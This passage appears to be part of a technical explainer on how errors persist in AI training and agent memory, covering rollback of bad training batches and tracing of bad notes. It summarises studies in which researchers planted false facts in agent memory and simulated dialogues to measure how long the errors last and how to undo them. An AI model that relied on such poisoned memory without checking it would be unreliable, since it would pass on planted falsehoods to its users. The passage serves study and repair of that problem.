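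Here η is the learning rate and each g is the change calculated from one batch of data. If the second batch was bad, subtracting η·g₂ would not undo its effect, because every later change was calculated from weights the bad batch had already altered. The reliable remedy is to return to θ₁ and repeat the later training without that batch. This requires a saved copy of θ₁, a record of the training data and the money for another run. Further training on corrected examples may be cheaper, but it can cause forgetting.

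A rewritten prompt lies between these cases. A developer can delete a lesson that has its own line, but if a model has merged ten lessons into a general rule, there may be no single sentence to remove.

### How bad memories spread

A bad memory is easy to delete, but it can do harm until someone notices it. *MemDoctor* (2026) reports a test in which researchers introduced errors into an agent's memory and tracked them through a dialogue. At the end, 80% of the distorted facts remained. Distortions raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points compared with a control. The increase was 68 points when the agent had no other evidence for the right answer, but only 10 when other records or images supported it. Keeping the original observations alongside the agent's conclusions can therefore limit the damage.

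An error can also remain after the note that introduced it is deleted. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how this could happen. A mistaken rule leads the agent to act wrongly, the harness stores the attempt, and the model later derives the same rule from it. Deleting the original rule leaves both the stored attempt and the new rule in place.

The proposed remedy is to store the attempts and their outcomes, write advice for each new task when it is needed, and discard the advice afterwards. In four comparisons using two models and two benchmarks, discarding the advice gave success rates 3.3 to 28.0 points higher than keeping it. This is good evidence that stored advice can hurt performance, but weaker evidence that errors in old advice cause errors in new advice. Advice derived from suspect advice was more often suspect itself in most of the settings tested,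 but the difficulty of the tasks could explain why both were suspect.

Repairing memory may not be enough if the error has already entered the conversation. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, planted a false statement in simulated dialogues and tried to undo it a few turns later. Restoring the correct memory reduced the remaining error by 70.2%, restoring the dialogue reduced it by 27.5%, and restoring both reduced it by 98.3%. The error also lasted longer in a memory with separate entries than in one that the system rewrote after every turn. Separate entries make it easier to delete a known mistake, but they also make an unnoticed one less likely to disappear.

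To trace an error's effects, a harness can record which notes were in the context during each attempt and which attempts led to each new note. A developer who finds a bad note can then look up which attempts and later notes need checking. If any of those attempts were also used as training data, the developer has to roll back the adapter too.
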